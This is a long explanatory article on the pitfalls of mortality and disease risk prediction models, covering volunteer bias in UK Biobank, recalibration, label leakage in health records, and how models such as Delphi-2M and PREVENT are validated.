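A mortality model's predictions reflect changes in people's habits during follow-up. Some people who smoked at baseline later quit, so the model's forecast for a smoker is an average over those who quit and those who did not. If the ten-year risk is 12% for people who keep smoking and 8% for people who quit early, and 30% quit, the model will predict 10.8%. An app that presents this figure as the risk of continuing to smoke understates that risk.

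The size of the gap that Lee and colleagues found is less certain than its direction. They acknowledge that doctors and patients chose who took statins, so the two groups differed in other ways. The study also created a difference by counting someone as treated if they filled a prescription at any time before an event or the end of follow-up. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year, before being prescribed a statin, counted as untreated, while someone who started a statin in year six must have reached that year without a heart attack.

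A made-up example of a drug that does nothing shows how strong this effect can be. In a group of 1,000 people, ten have a heart attack each year, so everyone's true risk over ten years is 10%. After five years, half of the 950 people who haven't had a heart attack start the drug. Over the next five years, 25 people in each group of 475 have one. The treated group's risk appears to be 25 in 475, or 5.3%. The untreated group also includes the 50 people who had heart attacks in the first five years, so its risk appears to be 75 in 525, or 14.3%.

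The results for the whole population do not depend on this sorting, so they allow a rough check. Among everyone with a PREVENT forecast of 7.5% to 10%, 8.1% had an event. If all of them had taken a statin for the full ten years and it had cut their risk by a third, which is generous for a moderate dose, their risk without statins would have been about 12%, still below the 13.5% in the table. But more than a quarter never took a statin and few took one consistently, so their untreated risk was probably closer to 9% or 10%, against a forecast of 8.6%. The same check on the older Pooled Cohort Equations gives an untreated risk of at most 6.8% for people with a forecast of 8.7%. PREVENT probably does underestimate untreated risk, but by less than the study suggests, and the older equations probably still overestimate it.

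### Who volunteers for a cohort

A cohort differs from the public from the start, because people choose whether to join. Only 5.5% of those invited to UK Biobank took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) compared participants with non-respondents and with national surveys in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*. The response rate was 9% among people aged 60 or over and 3% among those aged 40 to 44. It was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived.

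The volunteers were also healthier. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of volunteers smoked, compared with 22% nationally, and 25.6% were obese, compared with 31.5%. Only 4.6% of these volunteers reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9% in the national survey, although the two studies asked the question differently, which may explain part of the gap.

At ages 70 to 74, participants' death rate was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women. Their cancer rates were only 11.8% and 18.1% lower. One plausible reason for the contrast is that people who were already seriously ill did not travel to an assessment centre.

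A model that used only age and sex would reproduce this whole gap in its forecasts. A forecast of 5% for a woman in her early seventies would correspond to a risk of about 11% in the general population, because the national hazard is 1/0.445, or about 2.2, times as high. Inputs such as smoking and existing illness close some of the gap but are unlikely to close all of it. C-Score's good calibration among UK Biobank's volunteers does not show that it would be well calibrated in the general population. Fry and colleagues measured deaths over an average of less than seven years, and the gap may narrow as the participants age.

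Cohorts also miss people who died before they could enrol. A study of 65-year-old smokers, for example, includes none of the smokers who died at 58. The survivors may be unusually resistant to smoking's effects, which would make the hazard ratio for smoking look smaller than it would in a group followed from youth.

This can also cause errors in models that learn from medical histories beginning long before enrolment, as Delphi-2M does. If 1,000 people join at 60, the data contain 20,000 person-years between the ages of 40 and 60 and no deaths. A developer who treated those years as ordinary follow-up would train the model to predict that nobody dies in middle age. Statisticians avoid this with delayed entry, which counts each person as at risk of death only from the day they enrolled. This makes the death rates right for the ages at which the cohort was observed, but the data still lack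 the people who died before they could enrol.

### Reweighting volunteers to match the public

Researchers disagree about how much relying on volunteers distorts a cohort's findings about habits. Fry and colleagues argue that UK Biobank is unsuitable for estimating how common a disease is but can still give valid associations between an exposure and a disease. Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*, found that UK Biobank and 18 more representative British studies agreed closely on how established risk factors relate to causes of death.

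van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, are less reassuring. They took a sample of 687,491 people from the 2011 census who met UK Biobank's conditions for an invitation. They then fitted a model that estimated each person's probability of volunteering from characteristics that both sources had recorded, such as age, education, employment, housing and self-rated health. Each participant received a weight inversely proportional to that probability. If 8% of one type of person volunteers and 2% of another, each volunteer of the second type counts four times as much.

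Before weighting, 4.4% of UK Biobank participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census sample. Weighting raised the figure to 8.5%. Selective volunteering had also reversed some relationships. People born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health in UK Biobank, but about five percentage points more likely in the census. This would happen if older people in poor health tended to decline the invitation.

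Most associations between lifestyle and death changed little after weighting. Physical activity was the exception. Compared with people who exercised for more than 7.5 hours a week, people who did none had a hazard ratio for death of 1.34 before weighting and 2.03 after it.

The higher weighted figure does not establish that exercise matters far more than UK Biobank had suggested. Self-rated health is one of the characteristics that determine the weights, so weighting gives more influence to people in poor health, many of whom are inactive because they are ill. The weighted figure may describe the general population better but be little better as an estimate of the effect of exercise. Evidence on the direction of the bias also conflicts. *The association between a lifestyle score, socioeconomic status, and COVID-19 outcomes* cites a comparison in which inactivity was more strongly linked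 to cardiovascular death in UK Biobank than in representative studies.

Weighting makes the results depend heavily on the few participants from groups that rarely volunteer. Van Alten and colleagues estimate that the weighted cohort carries as much information as a representative sample of about 157,000 people, or 32% of the cohort's actual size. The weights also account only for characteristics recorded in the census, which excludes anyone who died before it was taken.

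### How wrong could a model be outside its cohort?

Developers often lack outcome data for the people a model will serve, so they cannot directly measure its error on them. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) show how to calculate an upper limit on that error from the cohort and public statistics. They measure error with a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome.

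Their method divides the characteristics that influence who volunteers into two groups. For some, such as age and income, a census gives the full breakdown in the population. For others, such as disability, the developer has only a national mean and variance. The ceiling is then

loss in the population ≤ average over the cohort of (w × φ × loss)

The factor w is the ordinary weight for the characteristics with a full breakdown. If an age and income group makes up 10% of the population and 5% of the cohort, w is 2. The factor φ covers the remaining characteristics by assuming the worst case. Suppose that in this group 2% of all cohort members, but 6% of disabled members, are smokers who died. Nobody knows how many disabled people the cohort should have contained, so the calculation uses 6%, and φ is 6/2, or 3. The model's loss on each smoker who died in this group is therefore multiplied by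 2 × 3, or 6.

If the assumptions hold, the result is at least as large as the true loss, because φ takes the worst case for every combination of inputs and outcome. The method finds the second group of characteristics by checking which ones need adjusting for the cohort to match the national means and variances. This upper bound stayed close to the true loss in simulated data, in records from the American All of Us research programme and in hospital data.

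Liu and colleagues did not test the upper bound on forecast error on UK Biobank, where two of its assumptions look doubtful. The first is that volunteering is unrelated to later death among people with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if people decline the invitation because they feel vaguely unwell. The second is that every kind of person in the population appears at least occasionally in the cohort, which is unlikely for people too ill to leave home. Even where the bound is valid, it only limits how bad the forecasts might be and does not correct them.

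### Repairing a model

The simplest way to update an old model is to rescale its baseline risk. The developer applies the model to a recent group with known outcomes, adds up the deaths it predicts over the time each person was observed, and divides the observed deaths by that total. Multiplying the baseline hazard by the result corrects the average. If the model predicts 1,000 deaths and 739 occur, the factor is 0.739, and a 10% forecast becomes 7.5%, as in the earlier example. Because this estimates only one number, 400 deaths are enough to determine it to within about 5%. But the weights don't change, so the model still ranks people exactly as before, and it can be right on average while overestimating risk for one group and underestimating it for another.

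Rescaling the coefficients corrects forecasts that are too spread out or too bunched together. The developer calculates each person's score, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on, and fits a new Cox model with that score as its only input. The new model gives a single slope, which multiplies all the old weights and so still leaves the ranking of people unchanged. With a slope of 0.8, a hazard ratio of 2 becomes 2^0.8, or 1.74, and a hazard ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.38. Developers can do the same with a neural network or a tree ensemble by treating its output as the score. But if statins have weakened only the link between cholesterol and death, a common slope also shrinks the weight for smoking, even though that weight was already right.

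Refitting re-estimates every weight from recent data and can add new inputs. It is the only one of these repairs that can correct the cholesterol weight separately from the others and so improve the ranking. It also needs the most data, and a ten-year forecast requires some people to have been followed for ten years, by which time the data are no longer recent. Even in PREVENT, which amounts to a refit on millions of people, the new weights and baseline absorb the effects of treatments that people started during follow-up. The forecasts therefore move closer to the average patient's risk under current care and further from the risk people would face if they did nothing. The effects of following the model's own advice can enter the new data in the same way.

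Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, found a way to update the baseline without waiting for another ten years of follow-up. They used data from American colon-cancer patients diagnosed between 1996 and 2005 to predict the survival of those diagnosed in 2006.

First they fitted a model to all 48,861 patients to get the weights. Then they kept the weights fixed and estimated the baseline again, using only the person-years from 2004 and 2005. A patient diagnosed in January 2004 contributed the first two years after diagnosis, and one diagnosed in January 1997 contributed years eight and nine. Together, the patients covered all ten years after diagnosis, so the whole curve reflected care in 2004 and 2005.

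The ordinary Cox model predicted 15.5% too many deaths within ten years among patients diagnosed in 2006. Temporal recalibration, which keeps the model's weights but resets its baseline using data from 2004 and 2005, reduced the excess to 9.5% and left the C-index at 0.788. Refitting the weights on those two years as well was no better, with an excess of 10.1%, because it relied on 2,900 deaths instead of 12,040 and the standard errors of the weights were about twice as large. Recalibration helped an older model more. That model, fitted to patients diagnosed between 1986 and 1995, underestimated ten-year survival by 12 percentage points, and recalibration reduced the error to less than 2 points.

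*Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* extends temporal recalibration to settings where people can die of several causes. According to the paper, standard recalibration may have to wait for new data, because the most recent patients may have only three years of follow-up when the developer needs to predict ten-year risk.

Temporal recalibration assumes that the weights have not changed. Developers can check this roughly by comparing the model's weights with weights estimated from the recent window alone. Recalibration also updates the model only to the period the window covers, so the 9.5% that remained may reflect survival that continued to improve after 2005.

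A mortality model trained on UK Biobank cannot learn current death rates for the first ten years after a baseline measurement. Unlike a cancer registry, which gains new patients every year, UK Biobank stopped recruiting in 2010, so follow-up in 2026 comes at least 15 years after each participant's baseline visit. A developer can organize the model by age instead of time since enrolment and learn the current death rate of 65-year-olds from participants who are 65 now. But those participants' questionnaire answers would be at least 15 years old, and nobody in the cohort is now younger than about 55.

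Developers can use national death registers to correct for both volunteers' low death rates and falling mortality. For each age and sex, the developer divides the national death rate by the average of exp(score) in a representative health survey and uses the result as the baseline hazard, while keeping the weights learned from the volunteers. The survey must have measured the same inputs in the same way, which is feasible for smoking and blood pressure but much harder for blood proteins or a week of wrist-sensor data.

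## How information about the outcome leaks into the inputs

A model can also fail on new people because its accuracy came from information that they cannot supply. Suppose the cohort data record whether each person ever entered a hospice. A model that uses this field will rank people by risk extremely well, but it will be no use to a healthy 50-year-old filling in an app's questionnaire, who cannot know whether they will enter a hospice in eight years.

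Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available when a real prediction is made. The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) compare label leakage to a clinical trial in which people accidentally find out who is getting the real drug.

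### Why excluding future data is not enough

The usual advice is the "no time machine rule", which excludes any input from after the moment of prediction. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that this rule is too simple. They judge an input by the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions, and consider some leakage appropriate.

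For a mortality model, cadence is when and how often the model runs. A score calculated once at a check-up cannot use next week's blood test, but a score that updates every day can. Perspective is what the reader of the forecast already knows. If a doctor has referred a patient to palliative care, a high-risk flag might help a hospital manager plan beds but would give the doctor no new information. Applicability is whom the forecast is for. A referral to a heart-failure clinic is a reasonable input for a model that ranks the clinic's patients, but not for one that advises healthy people.

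A model can satisfy the time-machine rule and still depend on what doctors have already worked out. The best example is a model that the software company Epic sells to American hospitals. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

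| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The predictions in the second row use no data from after the onset of sepsis. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids or tests before the patient formally met the criteria. Those orders are in the record with correct dates, and they show that a doctor was worried. When predictions made after those orders were excluded, the model did slightly worse than chance.

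The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' judgment, because earlier predictions also had less data to work with. The size of the problem varies between models. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of an updated version of Epic's model, whose AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first relevant order. It also cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. The care team's actions evidently carry a lot of information about how ill a patient is.

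### Diagnoses and treatments that give the answer away

Hospitals assign each diagnosis a standard code, largely for billing, and finalise the codes only after the patient has left or died. Someone who arrives with unexplained stomach pain may have appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest on the final list. A researcher who downloads the data may treat all of these diagnoses as known on the first day.

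Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much this matters using records of 180,640 patients treated in intensive care or the emergency department of a large American hospital between 2008 and 2019. Of their 422,534 admissions, 2.0% ended in death. The researchers trained three kinds of model to predict those deaths from the final diagnostic codes alone, deliberately leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that had used much more of the same records. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by about 113 and one for palliative care by about 98.

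Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 well-cited papers that had built prediction models on this database or its predecessor. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during a hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnostic codes from that same stay as inputs, although the documentation for both databases warns against it. They suspect that the practice is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but they could not check.

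Hospitals also fill in fields other than codes at the end of a stay. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its intensive-care mortality model had the total length of stay among its inputs. The model was supposed to make its prediction after 48 hours, when nobody knows how long a patient will stay. The researchers removed the field and replaced all their earlier results.

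A treatment for the outcome can reveal the outcome even when the treatment's date is correct. One published model used health records from Maine to predict who would develop high blood pressure within a year, and it reached an AUC of 0.870 on data from the following year. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos, 2021) reports that five of the model's six most important inputs were common blood-pressure drugs, such as lisinopril and amlodipine. The model had probably identified people who already had high blood pressure but no diagnosis in their records, so the doctors who had prescribed the drugs would have learned little from the forecast.

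Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues also showed the effect on their own data by predicting which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care, first with mechanical ventilation among the inputs and then without it. Ventilation usually starts after a patient enters intensive care, so it should not be an input. Removing it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care from 49% to 17%.

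Drug use can be a legitimate input. The PREVENT equations include statin use, which isn't leakage because the doctor knows whether the patient takes a statin on the day of the forecast, before any heart attack the equations are meant to predict.

### Records of unequal length

The length of a record can also reveal the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design in which researchers take each sepsis patient's record from admission to the onset of sepsis, and every other patient's record from admission to discharge. Events near the end of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear almost only in the records of patients who never had sepsis.

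Bondade (2026), in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, found a large effect of this kind. The study covered 741 people with mild memory or thinking problems, 240 of whom later developed dementia. The model's inputs summarised each person's clinic visits, including the number of visits and how quickly test scores changed. In the uncorrected version, the length of follow-up differed between people who developed dementia and those who did not, and the AUC was 0.934. Capping everyone's follow-up at four years reduced the AUC to 0.833.

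Further corrections brought the AUC back up to 0.859, so the uncorrected figure overstated the model's performance by 0.075. Removing leaks would not normally raise an AUC, which suggests that the size of each change depends partly on the order of the corrections. The cap also shortened some records, so part of the first drop may come from losing legitimate information.

### Diagnosis dates that lag behind the disease

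Death has an exact date, but a disease may be present for years before a doctor records it. A model that appears to predict a disease may therefore partly be detecting one that already exists.

Researchers can measure this in UK Biobank because it tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those tests with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among people whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The equivalent figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. Of the participants whose first record of diabetes came in the year after enrolment, 48% had blood sugar in the diabetic range at enrolment, and another 26% were just below it. Of those first recorded two to five years after enrolment, only 13% had been in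 the diabetic range.

A model that forecasts diabetes a year ahead can therefore score well by finding people who are already diabetic. The disease is recorded after it begins, so signs of existing disease look like early warnings, even though the inputs contain no information from the future. The blood-pressure model very likely had the same problem, since its drug inputs pointed to disease that doctors had treated but not yet coded.

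Mortality models avoid late labels, but many use diagnoses as inputs. "No diabetes on record" describes both people without diabetes and people with undiagnosed diabetes, and the model gives them the same forecast. Whether a diagnosis appears also depends on who gets tested. Among participants in the diabetic range, 99% of those who had taken the standard blood-sugar test in the previous year had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of those who had not. Some of those tests were probably done to monitor diabetes that had already been diagnosed.

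### Choosing the inputs before splitting the data

Developers usually set aside some participants' data to test a model. Leakage can also occur if they use that data to choose the model's inputs.

Suppose a study measures 3,000 blood proteins, none of which is related to death. If the developer keeps every protein whose link with death is strong enough to arise by chance only one time in a hundred, about 30 will pass. These proteins won't predict death in the test group if the developer chose them using only the training group. But if the developer chose them using everyone, including the test group, the same chance patterns will appear there and the model will seem to work.

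*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* measured the effect in brain scans of young people. Selecting inputs using all the data, including the test data, raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from 0.01, which is no better than chance, to 0.48. The correlation for age, which the scans predicted well anyway, rose by only 0.03. In Bondade's dementia study, using the test data to help choose the 20 best inputs raised the AUC from 0.840 to 0.866.

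Other steps can leak information in the same way. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney models, lists filling in missing values, rescaling measurements and tuning model settings as steps that developers should do using only the training data. It also warns against putting repeated records of the same person in both the training and test groups. The risk is greatest when there are many candidate inputs and few deaths. With thousands of deaths, chance patterns are weaker and leakage usually inflates measured accuracy less.

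### Where mortality cohorts can leak

Most of these examples come from hospitals or from studies of a single disease. A mortality model that uses only the baseline visit of a cohort study is much less prone to this leakage. UK Biobank's participants answered questions about smoking and sleep at that visit, before follow-up for deaths began, so their answers cannot contain discharge codes or palliative care orders. C-Score took its inputs from that visit.

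Linked records can reintroduce this leak. UK Biobank provides a "first occurrence" date for each disease, which Jeong and colleagues describe as the earliest date found in GP records, hospital records, self-reports or death records. A participant's first record of heart disease may therefore be their death certificate. If a developer turns these dates into a yes-or-no input for heart disease without comparing them with the baseline date, the input will include some cases that were recorded only because the person died.

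Later assessments leak the outcome in a similar way. UK Biobank invited some participants back in 2012 and 2013, and anyone who attended must have survived until then. The number of assessments attended would therefore look protective even if attending did nothing for people's health, like the useless drug in the earlier example of people who start treatment partway through follow-up. Follow-up time leaks the outcome most directly, and using it as an input raised the AUC to 0.97 in the heart-failure study described earlier.

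Survey data can also leak information about the outcome. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) attributes the reported accuracy of survey-based models that screen for heart disease to this leakage, not to the type of model.

### What leakage does to advice

Leakage inflates a model's measured accuracy, and it can also cause the model to give a leaked input the weight that should go to a habit. In a hypothetical cohort, nobody has cancer at baseline and follow-up lasts ten years.

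| | Died, among those who developed cancer | Died, among those who did not | Overall risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 smokers | 150 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 18.5% |
| 1,000 non-smokers | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 9.5% |

In this example, smoking nearly doubles the risk of death, entirely by causing more cancer. Suppose the developer includes "diagnosed with cancer" as an input without noticing that every diagnosis came after baseline. Half the people with cancer died and 5% of the others did, whether or not they smoked, so the model gives smoking no weight. Its AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a model that uses only smoking. But a new user's future diagnoses are unknown, so the model predicts a 5% risk for every healthy user, and an app built on it would have no basis for mentioning smoking.

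Leakage also leads to warnings that come too late. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for developers, gives the example of predicting death just as doctors disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The prediction will be right but useless. *From Sentiment to Signal*, which discusses models that read clinical notes, makes the same point about notes on comfort care. The wording of these notes reflects a decision already made, so a model that detects it "has learned nothing modifiable". An app that lists the biggest contributors to a user's risk would have the same problem if leaked fields topped its list, because the user can do nothing about them.

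Reverse causation is easy to confuse with leakage, but it calls for a different response. Suppose a man joins a cohort after an undiagnosed tumour has made him stop exercising. He can report his inactivity on the day he joins, and a new user in the same position would report it too, so it is a fair input to the forecast, and removing it would make the forecast worse. It becomes misleading only when an app presents his inactivity as the reason for his high risk and suggests that exercising again would lower it. Using the date on which doctors found the tumour a year later would be leakage, and the forecast itself would be wrong for new users.

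### How developers can check

The most important check is to rebuild each person's record as it stood on the prediction date and take the inputs only from that version. The date attached to an entry is not always reliable. Ramadan and colleagues point out that American hospitals mark which conditions were "present on admission", but staff add the marks after assigning the codes. They recommend relying on the time when the computer system stored each entry and stating in papers when each type of input became available.

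Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, show how much freezing the inputs early can matter. One version of their model predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUC of 0.998 from patients' full records and 0.871 from the first 48 hours. The AUC of a second version fell from 0.967 to 0.880. Some of the drop is legitimate, since doctors know more about a patient by the end of a stay, but a prediction that needs the full record comes too late to guide care during that stay.

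Freezing the inputs works best when everyone's records cover the same length of time. For outpatients, whose deaths come months or years later, Sainsbury and colleagues used one year of records as the input and deaths within three years as the outcome. The better version of the model had an AUC of 0.800, although there were only 41 deaths. In a cohort study, a developer could use each participant's GP records from the five years before the baseline visit and nothing later. People whose GP records don't go back that far would have to be left out or handled separately.

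Leaving a gap between the last input and the first outcome counted can show how much of a model's accuracy comes from deaths that were already imminent. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review, treats a stated and enforced gap as a mark of a good study. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends repeating analyses of hospital notes without the final 24 and 48 hours, while accepting that this discards some useful signals. A ten-year mortality model still has to learn from early deaths, so its developer can keep them in the data and report accuracy separately for deaths during and after the first year.

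Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, so someone who understands the disease has to read the list of the most influential inputs and ask how each one got into the record. The developer can then refit the model without the doubtful ones. Bondade did this with a dementia rating scale that might have been too close to the diagnosis, and the AUC fell only from 0.859 to 0.849, which suggests that the model did not depend on it. But removing the obvious inputs may not be enough because, as Yang and colleagues note, a doctor's suspicion can also lead to extra measurements of heart rate or blood pressure, which look like ordinary data.

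Testing a model on later patients does not reveal these problems. Ramadan and colleagues tested their models on the most recent fifth of admissions, and the blood-pressure model's developers tested theirs on records from the following year, but the new records contained the same leaks. A trial run on live patients would expose the problem with the discharge codes, because they would still be missing when the model made its prediction. It would not expose the problem with the blood-pressure drugs, which would already be in the record. Only someone who knew what the drugs were for would notice it.

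## Testing a model on later years and other populations

Testing a model on new records can reveal that it fitted chance patterns in its training data, that its death rates are out of date, or that it depends on how one health system keeps its records. The faults a test can catch depend on how the test data differ from the training data. A test cannot expose a leak that both sets of data share.

### From a random split to another country

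The easiest test is a random split. The developer sets aside perhaps a fifth of the participants, trains the model on the rest and uses it to predict who in the held-out fifth will die. This catches overfitting, where a flexible model fits chance patterns that do not recur in other people. A single split wastes data, so many developers hold out each fifth in turn and average the results, which is called five-fold cross-validation. Either way, the held-out people joined the same study in the same years as the others, so a model can pass even if its forecasts are badly wrong for people outside the study. *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, a review of how researchers test models, excluded studies whose only test was a random split, a design it calls "weak and inefficient".

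A split by calendar date is a harder test. The developer trains the model on records up to the end of 2019, for example, and predicts what happens to the same people afterwards. If death rates have dropped or doctors have started to diagnose a disease more often, the later predictions will be inaccurate. But the test still uses the same volunteers, a few years older, and the model has already learned from their earlier histories.

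Testing a model on later recruits, called temporal validation, also tests it on people born later. A 50-year-old who joined a survey in 2014 was born ten years after a 50-year-old who joined in 2004, and has probably smoked less and had different medical care. Even so, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of published advice, classes temporal validation as a weak design. Later recruits often go through the same clinics and fill in the same questionnaires as earlier ones, so testing on them doesn't reveal errors tied to those clinics or questionnaires.

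Testing a model in another country or health system usually changes the most conditions at once, including treatments, death rates and the rules for recording a diagnosis. A model that still ranks people's risk well there probably doesn't rely on the quirks of one database. If it does badly, the developer can't easily tell which difference is responsible. The new data may also lack some of the model's inputs.

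### What to measure

In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) list 27 items that researchers should report about a prediction model, whether they built it with regression or machine learning. They say that test data must not include anyone from the training data or be used to choose the model's settings, and that the test participants should resemble the people who will use the model. They write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and call the testing "evaluation", because a good result holds only for the people and period in the test.

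Researchers evaluate a model's discrimination, calibration and usefulness for decisions. Collins and colleagues recommend showing calibration as a graph of observed against predicted risk, because a single ratio can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk of death for 1,000 low-risk people and 5% for 1,000 high-risk people, so it expects 70 deaths. If 10 of the low-risk and 60 of the high-risk people die, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.0, even though the model predicted twice as many deaths as occurred in the low-risk group and too few in the high-risk group.

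Errors can cancel between groups of people in the same way, so researchers should also report results by age, sex, ethnicity and income. The PREVENT equations, for example, were well calibrated on average in a Californian health plan but not for its young Black members. Each group needs many deaths for its results to be reliable, because with only 100, chance alone can easily move the observed-to-expected ratio by 10% to 20%.

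Usefulness for decisions depends on what someone will do with the forecast. Suppose a health service offers coaching to anyone whose ten-year risk of death is at least 10%. By choosing 10%, it accepts nine unnecessary offers for each person it reaches who would otherwise have died. Decision curve analysis turns this trade-off into a score, called net benefit, for a threshold t and a group of N people:

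net benefit = (flagged people who die / N) − (flagged people who survive / N) × t / (1 − t)

If 60 of 1,000 people die within ten years and the model flags 200 people, including 40 of those 60, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160/9, or 0.022. Offering coaching to everyone gives 0.060 − 0.940/9, or −0.044, and offering it to nobody gives 0, so using the model has the highest net benefit of the three. But the formula counts every flagged person who would have died as a success, which is correct only if the coaching helps them.

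Collins and colleagues also point out that most machine-learning models, unlike regressions, cannot be reduced to a simple equation. Outside researchers can repeat these tests only if the developer gives them the model, which a company selling an app may not want to do.

### Why a ten-year test looks at past care

Researchers can check a ten-year forecast only for people who entered a study at least ten years ago. In real use, a developer has no outcomes from after the day of the forecast, so a strict test must use only training outcomes collected before the date of its first prediction.

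| Stage | Baseline | Deaths observed or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2006 or earlier | Up to 2016 |
| Test | 2016 | 2016 to 2026 |
| Use | 2026 | 2026 to 2036 |

A model that passes this test in 2026 learned from people who enrolled by 2006. For a 30-year forecast, they would have had to enrol by 1966. Developers shorten the wait by letting the training and test periods overlap or by testing shorter forecasts, but the test then doesn't match how people will use the model.

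*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes a dilemma for a developer who splits one dataset by date. Training on the earlier data produces a model of past patients and past care. Training on the later data leaves only patients from earlier years for the test, so it measures accuracy in a historical group. The guide advises against splitting by date while developing a model and suggests updating the model continually instead. A developer could also test a model trained on the earlier data and then refit it on all the data, but the published accuracy would be for the old version, and the version people use would be untested.

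UK Biobank stopped recruiting in 2010, so it cannot supply later recruits for testing a model. The remaining options are to test the model on later events in the same people or on data from another database, and Delphi-2M was tested both ways.

### Delphi-2M in three settings

Delphi-2M takes as input a list of a person's first diagnoses and the age at each one, along with sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. After each entry, it predicts a daily rate λ for death and for each of 1,256 diseases. If the rate stays constant, the chance of an event within a year is 1 − exp(−365.25 × λ). Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants up to 30 June 2020, then tested it without retraining.

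| People in the test | Events predicted | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100,639 held-out UK Biobank participants | Next diagnosis, up to mid-2020 | 0.76 |
| The same group, predicting ten years ahead | Diagnoses up to mid-2020 | 0.70 |
| 471,057 UK Biobank participants alive on 1 July 2020 | July 2021 to July 2022 | 0.69 |
| 1.93 million residents of Denmark | 2017 | 0.67 |

These AUCs are averages over hundreds of diseases, and the AUC varied widely between diseases. The team compared held-out participants of the same sex within five-year age bands, so differences in age could add little to the AUC. It had also used these participants to choose the model's settings, which breaks TRIPOD+AI's rule about test data. The effect is probably slight, because there were 100,639 participants and the model is fairly small.

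To test predictions ten years ahead, the researchers hid the last ten years of records before each diagnosis, so predicting a 2018 diagnosis counted as a forecast from 2008. But the model was trained on other participants' records up to 2020, which contained information about how common the disease was in 2018 that a forecaster in 2008 would not have had. The 0.70 shows that old medical history is still useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the model can predict ten years beyond its training data.

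The later-period test used unseen years, but about four in five of the participants had supplied training data, because the team had split the cohort at random. The researchers counted only diagnoses from the second year after the cut-off, so that illnesses already under way in June 2020 were less likely to inflate the result. Skipping the first year is probably the main reason the AUC was lower than 0.76, since the researchers saw no substantial shift in the pattern of diagnoses.

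Even a perfect result one to two years ahead would be weak evidence that the 20-year forecasts Delphi-2M can also produce are accurate. It makes these forecasts by simulating one event at a time and adding each to the person's history, so an early error can affect everything after it. Also, suppose death rates fall by 1.5% a year after the training data end and the model doesn't account for this. Its predicted rate will be about 2% too high in the test year, which is easy to miss, but its predicted cumulative hazard over 20 years will be about 15% too high.

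Shmatko and colleagues compared their simulations from age 60 with the records of more than 63,000 held-out participants, and the predicted disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the observed ones. But anyone with 20 years of records after age 60 had turned 60 by mid-2000 and survived to enrol in 2006 or later, so the data leave out people of that generation who died before enrolment. The researchers state that the model is unreliable from age 80, because few participants have been followed that far.

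### What changed in Denmark

The Danish test comes closest to the general public because it used national registers instead of volunteers. The team took everyone aged 50 to 80 living in Denmark on 1 January 2016, gave the model their diagnoses up to that date and counted new diagnoses in 2017. The AUC was only 0.02 below the British one, which suggests that diseases follow one another in a similar order in the two countries. However, this did not test the model on later years, because the British training data run past 2017.

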